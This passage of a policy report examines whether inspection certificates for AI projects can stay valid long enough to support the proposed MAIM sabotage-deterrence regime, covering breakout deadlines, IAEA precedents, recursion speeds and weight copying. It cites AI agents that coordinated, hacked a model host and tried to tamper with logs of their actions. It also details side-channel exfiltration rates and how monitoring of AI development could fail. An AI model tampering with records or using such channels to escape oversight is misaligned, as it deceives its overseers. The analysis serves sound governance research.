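# Can certificates for AI projects stay valid long enough to support deterrence?

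## Why a deterrence regime would need certificates for AI projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which a state that tried to gain dominance through artificial intelligence could expect rival states to sabotage the project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the regime and named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

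Deterrence by sabotage requires a way to pick targets. Most data centres do ordinary commercial work, and a state that cannot tell them from dangerous projects will either attack harmless sites or tolerate dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections. A successful inspection would produce what this report calls a certificate, a verifier's statement that a named AI project, model or site met agreed limits at a stated time. Software copies easily and changes fast, so that statement may no longer be true a few months later.

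### What there is to inspect

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program combines with the user's input to produce an answer. To train the model, a developer runs it on an enormous amount of text, images or other data, measures how far each output is from the target, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

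Inference means running a finished model. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with millions of users, or with thousands of copies working on research. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less compute than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records. Developers also put a scaffold around a model, which is software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. The scaffold changes what the model can do without changing its weights.

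AI projects run on AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications at once. Few companies can make the advanced ones, and most of those chips sit in large data centres. Compute is the processing work that chips do. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and average 40 per cent of that rate, they do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours of work.

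### The threat of sabotage

The argument for MAIM begins with a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may acquire weapons or an economic lead that let it dominate other states. The watching state sees a threat to its survival either way, which makes the project destabilizing. Hendrycks has since given an example of where the threshold for a destabilizing project might lie: an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors.

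Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable such a project, and they arrange the means on an escalation ladder:

- espionage against a developer's staff, devices and internal messages
- covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
- overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them
- physical attacks on the same targets
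- wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs go wrong often enough on their own that a developer may not recognize covert sabotage. They also want every side to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

On their account, the world is already close to this condition and can reach it without a treaty, because states only have to recognize the position they are in. But they also say that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief can be wrong, so even the owner of a harmless data centre has something to fear from MAIM, and therefore a reason to want proof of harmlessness that a suspicious foreign government would accept.

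### The two jobs of a certificate

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand transparency from each other, including inspections, so that they need not depend on spies alone to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use. Its precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Transparency would mainly benefit data centres that only serve consumers, which a rival might otherwise attack along with those running destabilizing projects.

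Unlike an overflight, an inspection of an AI developer's code and the commands on its machines would reveal trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI verifiers, which would analyse code and commands on site and release only a "simple compliance verdict", potentially disclosing nothing except whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models. Human inspectors could not easily do the same, because they cannot unlearn what they have seen. Hendrycks and colleagues give the proposal one paragraph and call it speculative but increasingly plausible. They do not say how long a verdict would hold, or what would happen to it if the facility changed its software the next day.

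With certificates of this kind, rivals can tell which AI projects to leave alone and which to suspect because their certificate is missing or has been withdrawn.

How suspicious a site looks without a certificate depends on how many other sites have one. Suppose a country has 20 large AI sites, and its rival is sure that exactly one houses a destabilizing project but doesn't know which. The rival gives each site a 1 in 20 chance of being the one. If 15 of the 19 harmless sites obtain certificates and the destabilizing site cannot, five uncertified sites remain, and the chance for each rises to 1 in 5. If all 19 harmless sites obtain certificates, the rival can identify the destabilizing site because it is the only one without a certificate. But if a destabilizing project could get a certificate as easily as a harmless one, the rival would learn nothing from the inspections, and the chance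 for every site would remain 1 in 20.

A missing certificate is evidence of a dangerous project only if innocent developers can be expected to have one. When some developers refuse inspection to protect commercial secrets, or are still waiting for an inspector, that evidence is weaker and harmless sites remain under suspicion. A rival would hold back while a dangerous project proceeded if it had been wrongly certified, and might attack a harmless site that had been wrongly denied a certificate.

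### The nuclear model

The obvious model for such a system is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency compares three kinds of information with one another: what the state declares, what inspectors collect in the field, and other information such as news reports, trade literature and tips from third countries. Krawec attributes the system's success to this cross-checking.

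Material accounting is central to nuclear safeguards. A facility measures all its nuclear material and files a list of each item's type, quantity, form and exact location. Analysts then check whether the quantities balance. If a plant began the period with 100 kilograms, received 30 and shipped 20, it should now hold 110, so a count of 108 would leave two kilograms to explain. Inspectors also compare the declared figures with their own measurements. The agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year, but it sets itself much shorter deadlines for detecting a diversion.

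The closest AI counterpart Krawec finds to the itemized list is a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it requires a central verification body with the power to compel developers to report. The inventory would also show only which machines are present, so judging a project's compliance would still require knowing what they are doing.

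The division of labour in nuclear safeguards would carry over to MAIM. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA inspects, weighs evidence and reports, while the UN Security Council and individual states decide on punishment. In his main example, whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of its obligations, and the agency reported the case to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and Iran accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Under MAIM, the verifier would likewise issue or withhold certificates, and rival states would threaten the penalty. But that penalty would be sabotage, which a single state can carry out without a vote by others.

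### Seven conditions and a circle

The seven conditions for deterrence listed in *Refining MAIM* (2025) help show how much deterrence depends on verification. The essay, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, draws on the general literature on deterrence. It groups the first three conditions as conditions on the red line, the limit whose breach triggers the threat. The right-hand column below adds to the essay's list by marking where each condition depends on verification.

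| Condition | Does it depend on verification? |
|---|---|
| 1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Partly: inspectors need a line they can measure, and a measurable line may leave ways around it |
| 2. The deterrer can monitor the red line | Wholly |
| 3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | Partly: the limits written into a certificate would define the line |
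| 4. The deterrer's capability is credible | Little, though inspections do help to locate targets |
| 5. The deterrer's will is credible | Partly: a government will hesitate to attack on a guess |
| 6. The threatened cost outweighs the possible net gain | Partly: a cheat discounts the cost by the chance of escaping notice |
| 7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits | Hardly |

MIRI considers the lack of clear, monitorable red lines the major problem with MAIM. Hendrycks thinks an intelligence recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI responds that others find a much faster recursion plausible, and that a state that waits for one is reacting as late as possible. MIRI adds that a developer could approach the red line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, without taking any single step that would justify an attack.

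The checklist omits the requirement that a certificate serves most directly, which is that compliance must keep a state safe. If rivals would sabotage a compliant project anyway because they cannot distinguish it from a noncompliant one, the threat of sabotage gives its owner no reason to stay within the limits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The sharpest objection in MIRI's essay is that this is circular, because a credible threat needs a red line that the deterrer can monitor, and the deterrer cannot monitor it without those inspections. MIRI sees one alternative, which is to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not destabilizing or assets outside AI. It says this appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that transparency obtained under such pressure would need the utmost scrutiny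 before anyone trusted it.

The objection is strong against a state that starts with no information, but spies and satellites already give every great power some. A government that can find its rival's large data centres but cannot see what runs inside them can make a crude threat against any of them, which gives the owner of a harmless one a motive to accept inspection. Iran offers a partial precedent for this too, since economic sanctions, which fell on much more than the nuclear programme, led to the talks that produced inspections. But the Security Council was putting pressure on a much weaker state and had the findings of an established inspectorate to go on. Between the United States and China, the crude threat would be against ordinary commercial property, and it is doubtful whether either would believe the other meant it. Threats could probably still get certification started, but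 they would have to be the indiscriminate kind that certificates are meant to replace.

MIRI itself prefers red lines much earlier in the process, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but MIRI accepts that restricting them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

No certification regime of this kind existed at the beginning of December 2026, and no government had announced one. The closest thing to a diplomatic opening was a dialogue between the United States and China. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held a first discussion of AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Over the next two days, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another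 exchange in or by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from the White House and China's State Council, and neither passage mentions inspections, declarations of chips or any other form of verification.

A government uses an incident channel to report what it chooses after something has gone wrong. A certificate would have to come beforehand, from a verifier the other side believes. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out an aim for the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models. This is somewhat closer to certification because a certifier would need agreed tests, but sharing methods commits neither side to letting the other apply them.

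Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

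## The sceptical argument and the deadline it sets

Suppose that the talks between Washington and Beijing did produce a system of certificates. A sceptic would expect it to fail anyway, because the software behind a certificate can change long before an inspector returns. Different critics of MAIM have supplied parts of this case. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate describes a project at one time.
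2. After that time, someone can make it false by copying the weights, finding better algorithms or modifying the model.
3. These changes leave little outward trace.
4. They happen faster than rivals can detect them and respond.
5. Deterrence needs assurance, or confidence close to certainty that no consequential breach is taking place.
6. Therefore certificates cannot support deterrence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of certificates has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is true by definition, but it doesn't specify how often a verifier renews the certificate. Premise 2 covers three mechanisms that work at very different speeds. Premise 5 is especially important, because anyone who thinks a fair chance of detection is enough to deter a state can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion.

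Premise 4 is ambiguous. If it means that a certificate can become false before the next inspection, it is plainly true but unimportant. If a thief copies a file of weights on Tuesday, Monday's certificate becomes false, but nobody has gained a decisive advantage by Wednesday. Rivals need to know whether they can discover the change and act within the breakout time. This runs from the first breach of a limit to an advantage they can no longer undo, and it can last months even when the change is instantaneous.

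### Three ways for a certificate to fail

Take a laboratory with a certificate dated 1 March, which states that it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The certificate may have been false when the verifier issued it. The laboratory may already have trained a larger model at an undeclared site, or altered its records. AI systems might even falsify records themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. An inspector who relied on such transcripts could have certified something false even if no human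 had lied.

Alternatively, the certificate may have been accurate on 1 March but out of date by 10 March, when the laboratory began a larger training run. If a certificate concerns capabilities instead of compute, even an honest developer might not know that it is out of date. MIRI points out that further training and scaffolds can extend a model's capabilities considerably after an evaluation, in ways its developers cannot entirely foresee.

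In the third case, the laboratory obeys the limit all year and every inspection confirms it, but a new method lets it reach a dangerous capability with less than 10^26 FLOP. The certificate accurately records that the laboratory stayed under the limit, but this no longer shows that it lacks the capability. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes another way this can happen, in which reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, gain new capabilities without a new training run.

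A certificate can also cover too small a unit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that use AI to improve AI. When improvements spread between them, the group can enter a self-amplifying phase, in which each advance speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, even if no organisation would be self-amplifying alone. Verifiers could then truthfully certify each laboratory as free of self-amplification while the group as a whole was self-amplifying.

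These failures need different remedies. Better inspections reduce the number of certificates that are false from the start, and more frequent inspections catch those that have become false. Neither fixes a limit set in the wrong place, which the parties have to renegotiate. The sceptic's point about speed mostly concerns certificates that become false.

### The deadline

For those certificates, premise 4 amounts to the claim that rivals cannot satisfy this inequality:

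**inspection interval + time to analyse + time to decide and act < breakout time**

The whole interval between inspections counts because a cheat who knows the schedule can start the day after the inspectors leave. Unannounced visits make that harder to plan, but a rival preparing for the worst still has to allow for the longest gap between visits.

The table below shows how many days each inspection interval leaves for everything else, assuming that the first inspection after a breach catches it.

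| Inspections | Breakout in two weeks | Breakout in six months | Breakout in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | None: the inspectors come 16 days too late | 152 days | 700 days |
| Every day | 13 days | 181 days | 729 days |

Suppose analysts need two weeks to be sure of what they have found, and a government needs another 30 days to decide and act. These figures are guesses, but they are not generous for a decision to attack another great power's property. The full response then takes 74 days with monthly inspections and 45 with daily ones. Both are far too slow for a two-week breakout but easily fast enough for the other two.

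So the choice between monthly and daily inspection does not change the outcome in any of the six cases. On these assumptions, it matters only if breakout takes between 45 and 74 days. If breakout is shorter, the rivals have to analyse and decide faster, because better monitoring alone will not be enough.

Governments can be slow to believe even good evidence. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear device in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result until they saw corroborating intelligence. The essay predicts that there will be nothing equivalent to those filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence, and that recognition will come slowly and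 in stages. If that is right, 44 days could be too short for analysis and decision.

The inequality also gives the longest useful life of a certificate, which is the breakout time minus the time for analysis, decision and action. With 44 days for those steps, a certificate could last 138 days if breakout takes six months and 686 days if it takes two years. If breakout takes two weeks, no expiry date is short enough.

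All this assumes that an inspection never misses a breach. In planning its checks on nuclear material, the IAEA has used detection probabilities of 90 per cent as its "high" level and 20 per cent as its "low" one. If each inspection has an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach, it takes 11 inspections for the total chance of detection to exceed 90 per cent. That would take 11 months with monthly inspections, or 11 days with daily ones. If analysis and action take 44 days, only the first four monthly inspections would come early enough to stop a six-month breakout, and the chance that all four miss it is about 41 per cent. Repeated inspections add nothing if inspectors look in the same wrong place each time, so the benefit of frequency depends on varying what they check.

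### How the IAEA set its own deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this inequality for decades. They start from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. In the IAEA's 2022 glossary, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The amount is higher for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further.

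The agency then estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components for a weapon. It assumes a well-prepared cheat, who already has every necessary facility, has practised with dummy components and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. It leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA's 2001 glossary states that detection should take roughly as long as conversion, and it sets a timeliness goal for each type of material:

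| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides | One to three weeks | One month |
| Either material in irradiated reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | Three to 12 months | One year |

The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activity exists.

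The first row has long drawn criticism. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, checked the conversion time against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) worked out from the shipping dates that Los Alamos must have made the bomb's last uranium components in nine days or less. He therefore accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days and was puzzled that the agency would give itself a month to notice.

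Cochran thought even a month was too short for the response. The agency's staff would not have time to write their report and get it through the Board of Governors to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. He also argued that the significant quantities were about eight times too large. Inspections, he added, were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member states. Since then, it has become harder for outsiders to check the agency's performance. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency's report on safeguards for 2015 gave no information on whether inspections had met their goals.

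Every timeliness goal in the table is at least as long as the longest conversion time beside it. A state that went straight for a weapon could therefore finish the components by the day the agency noticed, leaving no time for anyone to respond. By the sceptic's standard, nuclear safeguards would never have been worth having, yet states have continued to rely on them.

That is some evidence against the standard, but it applies only partly to AI, because AI breakout is by definition the point after which other states cannot respond. A state that diverts one significant quantity may get one bomb, and other states, some with thousands of warheads, can still respond.

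Cochran wanted to lengthen the breakout time by having states without nuclear weapons give up all enrichment and reprocessing plants, along with any stock of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium large enough for a bomb. MIRI's preference for red lines at chip manufacture follows the same logic of stopping people earlier when the last stage is too short to police.

The nuclear deadline is stable because metallurgy changes slowly. The conversion times in the 2022 glossary are the same as those of 2001, and the time Los Alamos took in 1945 would have fitted them too. AI verifiers would lack this advantage, because they would have to estimate breakout time for a process that nobody has yet seen from start to finish.

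### How fast an intelligence recursion could run

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that monitoring would be too slow. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. Arnold names four problems. First, chips, compute and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which may depend as much on algorithms, architectures and more efficient learning from data. Second, progress probably comes in rapid spurts. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, the spying needed to follow the work could itself provoke escalation, partly because a spy who monitors a rival's work can also steal it.

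He argues that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it before rivals clearly understood what had happened. He doubts that espionage and AI-assisted verification could keep up with the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which would take minutes, hours or days. He also argues that a state that knows it might miss a breach has a reason to attack on weak evidence, and that its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. In one of his examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence.

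This is a serious problem for certificates as well, because a short breakout time pushes analysts to decide sooner, and they will then condemn more projects that are harmless. Governments could save a month by authorising sabotage in advance, but this would make Arnold's mistaken attack more likely.

His main historical example is less convincing on speed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American ones, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised. That supports premise 3, since a large advance had left few outward signs. But DeepSeek did not gain a lead that its rivals were unable to undo. The episode shows that states can be late to notice progress, but not that progress can be too fast for them to answer.

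The claim that a recursion would last days to weeks is usually associated with David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM. The figure appears in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), as a summary of his view. Abecassis's essay gives no number for the faster recursion he has in mind. He adds that very little separates acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

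Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time. They add that if this is wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider margins. They answer Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That answer doesn't make a certificate any more reliable, though it may be a fair reason to prefer MAIM to having no policy at all.

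Even a recursion that takes "months to years" may be too fast for inspections to catch in time. If analysis and action take 44 days, as assumed above, a one-month recursion would finish before rivals could stop it, even with daily inspections. A two-month recursion would finish too soon for monthly inspections but not daily ones, and a six-month recursion would leave enough time with either. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it begins AI research at machine speed. MAIM depends on a recursion that is fast enough to frighten rivals into sabotage but slow enough for them to catch, and the range of speeds that meets both conditions is not wide.

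### The evidence from 2026

Nearly all of that exchange was conjecture at the time. Some measurements now exist, but they mostly track whether a recursion is approaching and only indirectly indicate how fast it would go.

Chan's co-authors on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By Anthropic's own figures, which the paper cites, the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

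That is a startling rise, but it measures the share of the work AI does, and progress need not speed up in proportion. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent went at the old pace, one task after another, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace on the same assumption, AI would have to do half the work. These figures are only a rough guide, because AI may also speed up the tasks that people still supervise closely.

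Whether acceleration can feed itself is the subject of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow two loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find better ones. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent, and acceleration sustains itself if

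**direct feedback + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1**

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by 0.5 per cent directly, and by another 0.3 per cent by making AI more capable. The total, 0.8, is below 1, so growth slows unless someone adds more researchers or compute. If AI becomes more useful and the second figure rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates even without those additions.

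To compare this with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, and estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent. They call this calculation rough and find that the gain has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

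Their model also separates full automation of research from an intelligence explosion, which the MAIM debate tends to treat as one event. Full automation would cross the red line that Hendrycks suggests, but it need not lead to an explosion, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. AI might also improve quickly at optimising AI without a similar gain in other fields. In both cases, breakout would take longer than the early pace of the recursion suggested.

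Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. They cite historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

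The deadline depends on how large a lead is too large to undo. Suppose that lead is two years of progress at today's pace, and the rival keeps moving at today's pace throughout. If the project accelerates smoothly to ten times that pace over 18 months, it gains a two-year lead after roughly 14 to 17 months, depending on how the acceleration is spread over the period. Even monthly inspections would be frequent enough, with most of a year to spare, if they caught the recursion near its beginning.

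Near the end of a recursion, responses based on inspections would be hopelessly slow. A response takes 74 days with monthly inspections and 45 days with daily ones. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, it would make about two years of progress, at today's pace, in the first case and about 15 months in the second. Premise 4 is therefore probably false early in a recursion and true late in it, which makes it very important to notice when the recursion starts.

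The start may be hard to see. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders knowing. They find that existing reporting rules either do not cover this work adequately or do not specify what companies must report. They recommend standard reports to governments and auditors on measures such as the share of research contributions made by AI. A certificate based on such figures would be more likely to catch the start than one based on visibly faster progress.

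The estimate of a year and a half could be too long or too short. Experiments may need more compute as models grow, and the limited data available suggest that this could prevent an explosion altogether. But full automation might also raise the pace abruptly at the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A breakout within days is still possible, but it would require a much faster acceleration than their central figures describe.

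Forecasts of the start date have meanwhile moved later and then earlier again. The best-known account of a fast recursion is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One of its co-authors suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update, from November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

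These forecasts mainly concern when a recursion will begin, and one that begins late could still be fast. But they suggest how often a verifier would have to revise any deadline based on expert opinion. A certificate with an expiry date calculated in December 2025 would have depended on assumptions that its authors had dropped by the spring.

### When detection comes too late to help

The deadline for sabotage may be earlier than breakout time implies. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute. If monitors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, he writes, they have provided "information, not a warning". Until the model is copied, a rival can stop the project by disrupting the data centre. After that, an attack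 on the original site would leave any copies of the weights elsewhere intact.

The safe course with a new model is therefore to act before its training run ends. Chan and colleagues say current frontier runs can last three months or more. If a run lasts 90 days, a response that takes 74 days under monthly inspection would arrive with 16 days to spare, and a modest delay in the decision would use up that margin. Under daily inspection, the response would take 45 days and arrive halfway through the run. Daily inspection offers a real gain here, even though superintelligence might still be a year away.

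Daley asks for evidence gathered continuously or at least during training, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that increase in steps. The early steps might be extra inspections or a suspension of market access. A government can take these steps on weaker evidence than it would need for sabotage, so graduated penalties would shorten the slowest part of the response. However, Daley warns that frequent reports, even if they are only summaries, could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a state that fears this will want to disclose less.

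The 90 days are also available only when the dangerous step is a long new training run. A developer that keeps improving a finished model through further training might never start one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs that remain. Chan and colleagues list both as possible ways around the delay that long runs impose on a recursion, though they do not know how far either can go. Either would also reduce the inspectors' warning time.

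## What a certificate is worth after model weights have been copied

Copying the weights is the quickest way to make a certificate false, and an inspector can't detect it by taking inventory. Diverting uranium leaves a shortfall in the plant's accounts, but when an employee copies a file of weights, the original stays on the disk unchanged.

Recovering a copy also achieves almost nothing, because a state that surrenders a hard drive cannot prove that it kept no second one. With uranium, inspectors can weigh what a state surrenders and compare the result with production records. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI models, contrasts models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Someone can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and build it into other products,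 and these derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of hardware.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model's weights is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 gigabits, at one byte per parameter. Copying it out takes 56 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, and about three and a half years at 5 kilobits per second.

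| Speed | 70 billion parameters | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 17 megabits per second | 9 hours | 5 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 51 years |

The right-hand column is closer to the leading models. Their weights already took up terabytes when RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect them. A thief who rounded each parameter to half a byte would halve all the times in the table, but the model would lose some quality.

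The two middle speeds come from experiments that used no network cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys such hidden channels. One team sent about 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel with ultrasound. Another made ordinary memory chips emit radio signals that carried 100 kilobits per second through a concrete wall. Power cables and cooling water can also carry data.

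MIRI proposes tolerating a small data leak instead of trying to stop every one. Verifiers would tap the authorised fibre links and check what passes through them. Metal enclosures, jammers, filters, sensors and surprise inspections would hold everything else to single-digit kilobits per second. The survey estimates that the equipment would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored chips, excluding guards and any hardware that inspectors destroy to look inside it. These are the author's expectations after three weeks of research, and the survey recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

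If the limit held, hidden channels would be almost useless for stealing a large model, because 51 years is far longer than the model would be worth having. But MIRI's example enclosure covers only one pod of eight racks, and a large site has many pods. A cheat who could combine the leaks from 100 pods could send out 500 kilobits per second, enough to remove a trillion-parameter model in about six months. Inspectors would still have several chances to find the channel in that time. A missing layer of defence would matter more. According to the survey, a pod protected only by commercial power filters could leak as much as 4.3 megabits per second through its power cables, which would remove the same model in three weeks.

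The authorised link is a bigger worry. MIRI estimates that serving customers requires a few gigabits per second, and at 5 gigabits per second a trillion-parameter model could be copied out in 27 minutes. So the scheme depends on the taps recognising weights disguised as customer traffic. Guards also have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a flash drive, and limiting bandwidth does nothing about copies made before the monitors arrived.

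Small secrets would also leak. A 10-kilobyte description of a better training method passes through a 5-kilobit-per-second channel in 16 seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that such insights, unlike weights, are not stored in a single file, and that some can be conveyed in a brief conversation.

RAND recommended hardware that caps how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Some of the security specialists it interviewed thought this extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive. The case for such a cap is somewhat stronger for a certificate than for a company's own security, because even an imperfect limit narrows what inspectors have to watch. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider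 it promising to use strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely, since verifiers would otherwise have to find every running copy.

### Theft, secret copies and open release

Whether copying the weights makes a certificate false depends on the certificate's contents and on who made the copy. A certificate about a model might include its test results and a promise that it runs only in one place. A certificate about a site would describe what the chips there do, and a certificate about a state might include a declaration that the state has no model above an agreed level of capability.

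| | Certificate about the model | Certificate about the site | Certificate about a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival or criminal steals the weights | Test results still hold; the promise about location fails | Holds, unless it says that no weights have left | Holds for the victim; fails for a thief certified as having no such model |
| The certified state secretly copies its own model | Test results still hold; the promise about location fails | Holds for the declared site | Fails if it says that every copy is declared |
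| The developer publishes the weights | Test results still hold; the promise about location fails | Holds | Fails for every state certified as lacking such a model |

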